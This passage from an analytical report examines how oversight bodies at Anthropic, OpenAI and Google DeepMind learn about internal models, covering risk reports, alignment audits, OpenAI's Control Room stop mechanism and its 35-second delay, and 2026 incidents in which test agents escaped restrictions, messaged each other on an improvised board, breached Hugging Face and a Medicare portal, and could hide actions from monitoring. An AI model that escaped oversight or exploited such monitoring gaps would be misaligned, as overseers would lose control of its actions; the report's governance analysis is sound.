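Anthropic also told Axios that it trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", and Model 2 was one of these. Readers of the report therefore know of two specific unreleased models out of many. Anthropic may have good reasons to consider the others unimportant, but outsiders have to take its word for that.

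Anthropic probably disclosed more than its policy required. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect a week before the report's coverage date, lets the company leave out an internal model that is about as risky as one it has already reported on. Model 1 may well have met that description. thezvi, who was initially sceptical of Risk Reports, wrote that Anthropic had revealed a lot of new information it could have withheld, some of it rather alarming. He found the report moderately reassuring, provided that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst of it.

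Some disclosures concerned safeguards that had not worked as intended. Anthropic has automatic filters to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with models and rate the answers.

Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, people inside the company disagreed about that rating. This is a good sign for oversight, since it means that the drafters held different views and that their disagreement was still visible in the published document.

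The public version redacts one incident in full. Under the July rule, at least 200 employees should have been able to read about it. Anthropic had shared redactions more widely for an earlier risk document, issued under version 3 of the policy. It made that redacted text available to its internal Stress-Testing Team and to technical employees more broadly, and promised to ask reviewers whether each redaction was appropriate.

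According to thezvi, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not, and should at least ask for one next time. The Trust may have been satisfied with its briefings, but a review would have tested whether an outsider with the full text agreed with Anthropic about which models belonged in the report.

### Permission before the audit

The Responsible Scaling Policy requires the RSO to approve "relevant" decisions but doesn't define which decisions are relevant. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates, gives a better idea of how this works for internal models. One goal, set in February 2026 and now archived under *Previous goals*, concerned alignment audits, which check a model for signs of dangerous aims or habits.

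Anthropic promised to complete the audit before publicly releasing a significantly more capable model. If an internal model posed notable new risks, the company promised only to complete the audit within "a reasonable period" after staff had begun to use it. The RSO "can (and usually will) allow a temporary internal deployment" in the meantime. The deployment needed a second approval once the audit was complete.

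The RSO therefore has a substantive role in internal deployment and should learn of at least some new models before staff use them widely. Anthropic's own staff run the audits. The company wrote in February that its practices were already fairly similar to the goal, so the routine probably began earlier.

But the RSO usually gives the first approval without the audit's results. If staff started using a model on 1 March and the audit ended on 10 April, the model could spend 40 days helping to write the code that trains its successor before anyone knew whether it had dangerous aims. Anthropic did not specify how many days a "reasonable period" lasts, so the gap could be shorter or much longer.

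One argument for this order is that a small, closely monitored trial can expose behaviour that a test misses, because a model may recognise a test. thezvi agreed that such trials are valuable if the company monitors them properly. But the trial would need to stay small, and the goal did not limit the number of users or the systems the model could reach.

On 19 October 2026 Anthropic retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals worked best. It reported that it had tested its alignment arguments against deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. It also dropped a routine check of training data that had found nothing new. The RSO may still approve internal deployments in the same way, since the policy itself requires Risk Reports to review past decisions about them. However, Anthropic now lists the promise of a second approval among its former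 goals.

### "Eyes on everything"

A more ambitious goal on the same roadmap could bring Anthropic much closer to a complete list of its models. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to move toward an "eyes on everything" state for its internal AI development. It wants "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" and plans to use AI to search them for problems, including security threats and worrying conduct by insiders (both employees and AI systems).

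If these records included the creation of Model C, each time someone loaded it, and who loaded it, the RSO would not have to rely on the twelve users to mention it. Whether they did would depend on what counts as "critical", and a team that regarded Model C as test equipment might not consider creating it a critical activity.

The goal's wording and target date were the same in October as on Anthropic's roadmap in May. When Anthropic updated the roadmap on 19 October, it recorded progress or changes on several other goals but not on this one. Work may still have happened, because Anthropic uses the roadmap's log mainly for completed and altered goals. The timing is tight, though, because Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have reached most of its goals by then.

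Who can read the logs matters as much as what they contain. If only the security team can search them, the RSO would learn only what that team chose to pass on. If the RSO can search them, the RSO could check management's list, but someone else would have to review the records of the RSO's own conduct. A director on the safety and risk committee or a member of the Trust could do this with help from a technical specialist. Anthropic shares the unredacted roadmap with all full-time employees, the board and the Trust, so any of them can read the full version of the goal and object if it gives the wrong people access to the logs.

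The AI that searches the logs also needs checking. In February, Anthropic used Opus 4.5 to supervise work by Opus 4.6, a closely related model that might have the same blind spots. An AI could also be trained to overlook certain activity, and the people best placed to do this are the insiders whom the logs are meant to help catch.

Another project may produce part of a model list sooner. Anthropic reported in October that it had built a prototype that checks whether a given output came from a specific set of model weights. As part of this work, it began digitally signing all the text its models produce internally, and the signatures had already revealed one harmless fault. Anthropic's purpose was to detect tampering, but if the signatures could also identify the weights, a tally of a month's traffic would show every model that had produced anything. Model C would appear separately from Model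 B, because the training that removed C's refusals changed its weights. A stored model that produced no output would not appear.

In February, Anthropic also considered a pilot in which staff would access every model through a controlled interface, even for research and training, instead of handling raw weights. This would have let the company record all use at a single point. The pilot was not one of the two projects the company selected in April.

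### Control Room: a register of jobs

OpenAI announced its own central record, Control Room, on 9 November 2026. It tracks research jobs that draw output from a model and can cut them off. OpenAI introduced it after a series of incidents in which its agents escaped their restrictions.

Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, described how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as an experiment or a round of tests, and the job's code requests a unique ID from Control Room.
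2. If the job is agentic, meaning that a model acts over many steps and may use tools, it must be linked to an approved safety case.
3. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends its ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
4. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
5. If someone has ordered the job to stop, Control Room records it as terminated, and the engine refuses to produce anything more for it.

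The last step takes up to 35 seconds. The engines handle so many requests that they rely on stored copies of recent authorisations, and an old copy can remain valid for that long. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests, so nobody can escape oversight by crashing it.

OpenAI put the stop in the inference engine because research teams write and change their own code constantly, and any of that code might contain a mistake. A terminated job may keep running, but it gets no more output from a model, according to the technology news site CIOL. CIOL also reported that OpenAI still expected to need several days to bring in its remaining research workloads when it made the announcement. The company continuously checks for unauthorised inference engines that might bypass the system.

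The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop a job. OpenAI's staff first have 30 minutes to check a serious alert, so if everything works, the job stops at most a little over half an hour after the alert. In an incident that September, staff took about two and a half hours. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

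A register of jobs is not a full inventory of models, because a model that runs no job might not appear in it. The same model may also run in many jobs, and a job may call several models. CIOL described a stop as working across all the models tied to a job ID, so OpenAI can probably work out which models a job has used.

Suppose OpenAI has 40 models in storage and its research jobs use 25 of them in a month. Even a complete register for that month would show only those 25. The other 15 might be old checkpoints of no interest, or they might include a dangerous variant that someone plans to use next month. An overseer could find them only by comparing the register with the storage records.

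The register may also miss a model during the first and longest stage of training, when the model learns from existing data and does not need to generate output. A training job at this stage might make no requests to an inference engine. OpenAI's account covers the sampling of output during later training, so the model would probably enter the register then.

Control Room would improve oversight of Model C. The twelve users would need a job ID to run it on the research systems and a safety case for agentic work. When two of them began to use it for something else, they would have to register a new job or misuse an existing ID, and either would leave evidence. Whether anyone noticed would depend on who approved the safety cases and whether that person compared them with what the jobs did.

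The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would benefit from read access to this register. Raj describes only researchers and monitoring tools as using Control Room, and does not mention the committee. The committee can require reports, so it could ask for a monthly extract, but management could leave jobs out of it.

OpenAI had some of this information before Control Room existed. After its agents attacked another company's systems in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from producing output in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI reported that staff then "worked through each workload individually" to decide what could resume. They would almost certainly have needed some list of workloads to do that, and the SSC could have asked for it.

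### When the committee is known to have acted

In September 2024, when OpenAI made the SSC independent, it wrote that the committee had reviewed the safety assessment for the release of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. This does not show that the committee asked for changes or saw the tests behind the assessment.

In a 2025 interview with O'Brien, Zico Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. The committee may need confidentiality to get frank answers from staff, but it also means that outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has delayed any models or approved them all.

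GPT-6 Astra is the most important case since then. OpenAI did not mention the Safety and Security Committee in its August 2026 post on the training pause, and its framework leaves such decisions to management. The pause should therefore count as management's decision unless OpenAI attributes it to the committee.

OpenAI's use of "we" makes this hard to check. In its account of the Hugging Face response, OpenAI wrote that "we paused frontier model inference", which could refer to the chief executive, a group of engineers or the board. Kolter might have demanded the pause or learned of it afterward. OpenAI could settle this by adding a sentence to each announcement stating when the SSC learned of the matter and whether it approved the decision. That would not reveal anything sensitive about the model.

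### Google DeepMind's launch documents

Google DeepMind reports on its models mainly when it launches them. It publishes model cards, which describe how it made a model, what the model does and what it is for. According to Google's 2026 progress report, the company also published a report on how it had tested Gemini 3 against the danger levels in its Frontier Safety Framework and why it "ultimately deemed it safe to deploy".

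Documents like these can show what evidence the company had before a release. They are less suited to internal models, because a launch document would not normally cover a model that the company will never launch. Staff might use a stronger successor to Gemini 3 for months before it had a model card. Anthropic would have had no reason to mention Model 2 in its launch documents, and disclosed it in a report on the company's activities as a whole.

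Google reports that one of its teams, which imitates malicious users to look for unexpected problems, completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. The exercises covered text, images, audio and video, and the team tests for child safety, harmful content and the risks of AI agents. The total gives little indication of what reached the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC), which could have received all the results, a one-page summary or only the results that delayed a launch.

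Google's description of launch governance does not mention the RSC, though the council may have given its advice before a model reached the Launch Review forum. The company's 2023 account is still the best description of what the council receives, but it describes a general process, and Google has since reorganised the teams involved.

### The six questions in practice

The table compares the three oversight roles based on what the companies report about their practices. "Not shown" means the point is unclear from these reports. "Not disclosed" means someone at the company declined to answer.

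| Question | Anthropic: RSO | OpenAI: SSC | Google DeepMind: RSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the overseer know that the model exists? | Yes for Models 1 and 2, if the RSO approved the August report as required; not shown for every other internal model | Yes for o1, a released model; not shown for internal models | Often from the proposal stage, according to the 2023 account, if researchers report the project |
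| Does the overseer know who uses it, and for what? | In broad terms, such as "heavily" for coding | Control Room records jobs; the SSC's access is not shown | Not shown |
| Does the overseer see the evidence itself, or a briefing? | A long report with test results; access to the underlying records is not shown | A safety assessment for o1; access to the tests behind it is not shown | Assessments and test results, according to the 2023 account |
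| Does it arrive in time to act? | Approval comes before internal deployment, but usually before the alignment audit is complete | Not shown for internal use; whether the SSC has ever halted a release is not disclosed | Early enough to change a project, according to the 2023 account |
| Can the overseer check that the list is complete? | Not yet shown; Anthropic aims to have central records by January 2027 | Not shown; Control Room would reveal active jobs but not every stored model | Not shown |
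| Can management withhold anything? | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

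## What incidents and staff accounts show about who knew what

Management writes most of the reports described so far, so they are weak evidence of whether it withholds anything from an overseer. Incidents can reveal more, because victims, lawmakers and former staff afterwards press the company to say who knew about the event and when. With enough dates, one can work out when staff, the overseer and the public each learned of it, and where the information was held up.

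### OpenAI's board in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, one of its directors at the time, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice and learned of the launch from Twitter. She also accused Sam Altman of repeatedly giving the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

If she is right about the launch, the directors heard of ChatGPT, OpenAI's most important product, when everyone else did. A manager might honestly have thought it too minor for the board, since it was a chat version of a type of model that developers could already use, and OpenAI introduced it as a research preview. But the possibility of such a misjudgment is also a reason not to let managers decide what is important enough to report.

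In the other episode, Microsoft tested an early, unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing with users in India in late 2022. A joint OpenAI and Microsoft safety board was supposed to approve such tests but had not approved this one. The *New York Times* reported the test in June 2024, based on the account of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), an OpenAI director heard about the test from an employee in a hallway, after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

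OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. OpenAI then hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm conducted dozens of interviews, read more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Bret Taylor, the new chair, cited this review when he responded to former board member Helen Toner in 2024.

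The review addressed why the directors dismissed Altman, not whether they knew about ChatGPT in advance, so it does not refute her. OpenAI published only a summary of the report. The evidence about India is stronger because Microsoft confirmed the test. Neither episode involved the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which did not exist until 2024.

### Four incidents from 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each confirmed at least one incident involving a model under test. The dates for OpenAI come from its technical report and from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. In September Google confirmed an incident in a May test of its Gemini model. "Not stated" means that the sources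 for that row do not give the date.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company noticed | When the overseer was told | When outsiders were told | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, traced to the attack on 20 July | SSC: by 21 July; first date not stated | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | 9 days from the start of the attack until OpenAI traced it, 10 until the public knew |
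| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June in Australia (18 June in the US) | By 12 August | SSC: not stated | Australian government on 10 September, the public in late September | Up to 54 days to notice, 83 to tell the government |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Not stated | RSO: not stated | 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest breach |
| Google: Gemini test | May | Not stated | RSC: not stated | September | 93 to 152 days |

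The delays are not directly comparable, because those for Anthropic and Google combine the time the company took to notice with the time it took to publish. Going by the published dates, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) could have known in April and kept the matter confidential, or could have first heard of it in late July.

### The warnings before Hugging Face

OpenAI took only a day to connect the alert of 19 July with the attack on Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. But some OpenAI staff had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier.

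In late May an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and those on call decided it did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After another alert on 5 July, staff opened a formal security incident and made repairs, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face's systems began four days later.

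OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the message board and its significance were "not apparent to the leaders responsible" for the July response. Some employees had known of a warning sign for about 46 days before the attack, and an alert had been on record for 14 days, but nobody permanently stopped the tests. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

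Zico Kolter's right to see the safety information that OpenAI Group's directors receive would not have helped the SSC much. If the leaders running the response did not know about the message board, the directors probably didn't either.

Some evidence suggests that people at OpenAI knew more than this. In a letter to Altman, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cites an employee who told *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". He also cites outside researchers who suggested that OpenAI knew by June that its agents were exchanging messages on an abandoned German website, and had acted to cut off their access. Neither claim identifies anyone who decided to keep the news from the committee. The employee's remark could also be true if many people each knew of an incident or two and nobody had connected them.

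The evidence shows that the leaders responsible did not know everything their own staff had seen. It does not establish whether anyone deliberately kept the SSC uninformed, because OpenAI has not published who told whom in May and June.

### A real counterpart to Model C

The model behind most of the attack resembles the hypothetical Model C. It was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, only a few staff used it, and it ran with reduced safeguards in the tests. An overseer who was told about models only as they neared launch would not have learned of it.

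Greg Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, and 28 colleagues asked OpenAI in August how it had classified the models involved under its Preparedness Framework, on what date, and who had done it. In a follow-up letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) listed this among the questions OpenAI had not answered. If staff never assessed the models, the SSC had no Capabilities Report to review.

OpenAI also had trouble accounting for every copy. Its technical report says staff had reported that all work with this family of models was shut down, and the weights locked, by 23 July. Staff then found another, little-used checkpoint from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI had overlooked it for six days, even while searching its own systems in an emergency. If management had assured the SSC on 24 July that the whole family was shut down, it would have been an honest mistake.

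This is better evidence than any of the published rules that an overseer needs a second source for the list of models, since a list can be incomplete even if nobody hides a model.

### When the committee heard

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its review of the incident had "oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". It also said it was regularly briefing the committee on new controls in its research systems and on their effects. A spokesperson repeated the point about oversight to Fortune (2026) three days later.

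So the committee knew within about a day of OpenAI tracing the attack to its own agents, which is fast for part-time directors. But the statement does not specify when the committee was first briefed, whether anyone had told it about the earlier alerts, or whether members saw records of the agents' actions or only management's account.

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes the investigation and repairs as "subject to review" through the company's safety governance and explains what the SSC is for, but does not mention any decision or recommendation by the committee. In September, Blumenthal asked for details the report had left out: when the committee learned of the breaches, what part it had in the investigation and the work with outside auditors, and whether anyone had rejected its recommendations. He set a deadline of 24 September.

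The technical report promises clearer rules on when staff must escalate a model's misbehaviour, which teams must take part in the response, and who may decide to pause or restart work. The list does not include a deadline for telling the SSC.

A reporting deadline would have to be drafted carefully. A rule requiring OpenAI to tell Kolter within 24 hours of any serious alert would probably have failed on 27 June, because the staff on call did not think the alert was serious enough to stop the evaluation. A monthly list of all alerts, including those staff had dismissed, would have worked better. If the June list had arrived on 1 July, the committee would have had ten days before the attack to ask about the alert, though five part-time directors might not have noticed it.

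### Medicare

An internal OpenAI agent given a task about medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the incidents, and it noticed them only because it had begun searching old records after the Hugging Face incident. The search includes runs from as far back as November 2025. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI was using about 7,000 graphics processors to review about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents.

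An oversight committee could not carry out a search of that size itself. It would have to ask management what the search had covered and what remained, and the answer might change every week.

OpenAI then knew about the breach for 29 days without telling the Australian government. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before it spoke to anyone affected. He also told the inquiry that staff were "thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

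These ordinary reasons could just as easily delay a report to an overseer. An engineer who regards a breach as a technical fault might tell the security team, which might want to be certain before telling a director. OpenAI was regularly briefing the SSC in July. If the briefings continued into August, members may have heard about Medicare weeks before the Australian government did, or they may have read about it in the news in late September.

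The message also travelled slowly after OpenAI sent it. OpenAI emailed an address that the agency running the portal keeps for security tips from the public. Agency staff first saw the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Similarly, a company could put a notice in a director's document folder and record that it had informed the committee before the director had opened the notice.

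OpenAI has since become faster at detecting and reporting incidents. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitored models in training tests in real time, and that it had alerted the government of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. A monitoring model also caught the September incident that led OpenAI to pause training, according to The Insider, and that monitor can now order a stop through Control Room. Faster detection gives the SSC a chance to learn of an incident in time to respond, if someone passes on the alert.

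### Anthropic, Google and the cases nobody has seen

Much less is public about the incidents at the other two companies. Under Anthropic's policy, the RSO receives reports of possible breaches of the policy, but a model that escapes the limits of a test has not necessarily caused one. Jared Kaplan, if he is still the RSO, may well have heard of the incidents through his role as chief science officer, but that is an inference.

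Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the inquiry that after the Hugging Face incident the company searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government websites and found none.

Google reorganised in August 2026, after the incident in May and before confirming it in September, so anyone who knew of the incident in May may have had a different manager by September. The public dates do not show whether the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) discussed the incident in May, in September or not at all.

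These four cases are a poor basis for ranking the companies, because a company that searched less for incidents would look better. OpenAI has the longest record partly because Hugging Face detected the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July, four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI then reviewed a vast amount of old data and disclosed some of what it found.

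Disclosed incidents are also a selected sample because most of them affected outsiders, who could complain or had to be warned. The public might never hear about a model that misbehaved only on its developer's own machines. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. In a September letter, Casar complained that OpenAI still had not counted how often its models had reached the internet without permission during training and testing. Casar also noted that METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face incident, could examine only part of the period.

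Deliberate concealment is the least likely kind of case to appear in such a sample, because people who hide a model from an overseer will also try to hide it from everyone else. The absence of such cases from the table is therefore only weak evidence that concealment doesn't happen.

Harsh penalties for disclosure could make the sample of reported incidents worse. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) quotes Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia, who fears that companies will hide weaknesses if reporting them automatically brings punishment or a shutdown. Inside a company, a research team that loses computing time whenever it reports an incident to the SSC would likewise have a reason to classify the next one as a minor fault.

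### The dismissed employees' letter

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who could have told the committee a lot about these events. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Jasmine Wang had co-led the safety case programme.

On 8 October they published a letter addressed to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They argued that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now end a career, nobody at the company could tell what was allowed.

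The letter gives an account of each case:

- Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies as they stood, while the company was still working out its rules for an investigation without precedent.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, which includes being able to check their behaviour by reading their written reasoning. He had discussed this with board members and executives, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material.
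- Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT staff to end her access, which they failed to do. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

The three denied leaking a story about models that are harder to monitor to The Information, a technology news site. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, and wrote that nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them.

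They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers keep talking openly to outside safety groups under clear written rules.

OpenAI says the three researchers it fired had all mishandled sensitive information. It told AFP on 1 October that they had done so "outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. In a note published the day after the letter appeared, OpenAI's research leaders claimed that an investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that OpenAI had dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and agreed that keeping models monitorable required a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety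 researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the note in full.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private and has not published its evidence. Korbak posted that the company told him only verbally, and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The employees may have broken a rule, but their dismissal may still have frightened people who haven't broken any. The fear that OpenAI would abandon embedded evaluators has not come true so far, since it signed agreements with four outside firms in November.

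The exchange does not include the SSC's view. Research leaders, who are part of the management the SSC oversees, wrote the note, and it does not mention the committee. The SSC may have replied privately or asked to see the investigation file. Paul Christiano had joined the committee only weeks earlier, so at least one member had the technical background to question both sides closely.

Whatever the truth about the dismissals, the SSC has a direct interest in how staff understand them, because an employee willing to approach a director is one of the few sources that management does not prepare. A director reportedly learned of an unapproved test that way in the Indian case, and Balesni's account suggests that such conversations still took place in 2026. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* quotes current and former OpenAI employees who had already written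 in 2024 that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome the companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight.

Even a small change in people's willingness to speak can make a large difference. Suppose each of the twelve users of Model C has a 10% chance of telling the committee about it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is about 72%:

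1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72

If a dismissal elsewhere in the company lowers each person's chance to 2%, the committee's chance of hearing falls to about 22%:

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.22

The percentages are invented, and in practice one person who speaks up might encourage colleagues to do the same. OpenAI could reduce the fear without reopening the three cases. It could promise in writing that no confidentiality rule prevents an employee from describing a model to a member of the SSC.

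## What outside reviewers and the law add

An outside reviewer who tells a director about a hidden model risks less than an employee who does so, because the employee could lose their job, while the company can only decline to invite the reviewer back. Most of the evidence on what reviewers see comes from Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit evaluation group, has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments five times since October 2025, according to METR's *Updates*.

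### What METR could check in the Risk Reports

An outside reviewer who reads an unredacted report can judge whether the public version hides anything important. For METR's first review (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic again supplied an unredacted report, along with other material, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Opus 4.6. METR thought that report generally presented its evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in places.

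METR disagreed most sharply with the February 2026 Risk Report's section on automated research, which relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer, about 6% of the total, as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. If Anthropic followed its own procedure, the report had already passed internal review and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) had approved it, so METR caught a mistake that the company's own checks had missed.

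METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any key field. The second reason depends on Opus 4.6 having many outside users who might have noticed such an ability, so it wouldn't apply to a model that only Anthropic's staff can use.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined part of the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. According to thezvi's summary, METR questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk was low. Reviewers who see only the report can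 test its reasoning, but they cannot tell whether its drafters left out a model.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR had much wider access for an investigation that ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave it data on training and computing, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

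The investigation covered at least four models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October 2026, and an unreleased model from 2022. Anthropic gave METR these code names, and METR understands that the company uses different ones internally. A reviewer who came across an unfamiliar name in a log or an interview might not know whether it referred to one of these four models or to a fifth. Anthropic could solve this by giving its reviewers a list that matches the code names to the internal ones.

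Anthropic had reported in its documentation for another model, Haiku 5.5, that progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's corresponding figure was higher, at 1.9, because it included newer unreleased models. If Anthropic had left those models off the list, METR would have found a smaller acceleration and could not have told from the remaining scores that any models were missing.

Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the data as test scores for every model Anthropic has built. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) She probably means the main models, since Anthropic also trains many exploratory versions.

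Anthropic's August report had said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Under its policy, a doubling is the threshold for treating a model as "highly capable", if automated research is plausibly a large part of the cause. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. The published statement was accurate but didn't show how close the company was to the threshold.

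METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the stronger view of Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. According to Rodriguez, a later filing for Anthropic's share sale states that the company has now done so. Crossing the threshold should make outside review compulsory for any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers these models.

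Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful for its conclusions. METR had the right to say so, and admitted that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its first RSO, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable case for withholding them from the public, but not from Anthropic's board or the Trust, which could read METR's full text without passing anything to a rival.

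### Reviewers and the incidents

Preparing material for an outside reviewer can uncover problems before the reviewer reads anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations. The search missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August only because they were assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic published the finding on 9 September, at least 221 days after the break-in.

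Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Because one of Anthropic's models was judging the conduct of others, METR has reason to examine some of the transcripts itself. METR is now investigating the incidents, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

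METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, each had one researcher work inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August in a separate trial, testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They had escorts on site, and the OpenAI devices they used never left the premises.

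They found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring. OpenAI has since told them that it fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified the fixes. Such a flaw also makes any model inventory that relies on the monitoring records less reliable, because the records could be incomplete without anyone at OpenAI knowing.

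OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the researchers could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require reports from OpenAI's leadership, so it could ask for the full report. There is no public information on whether it has done so.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outside specialists with continuing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

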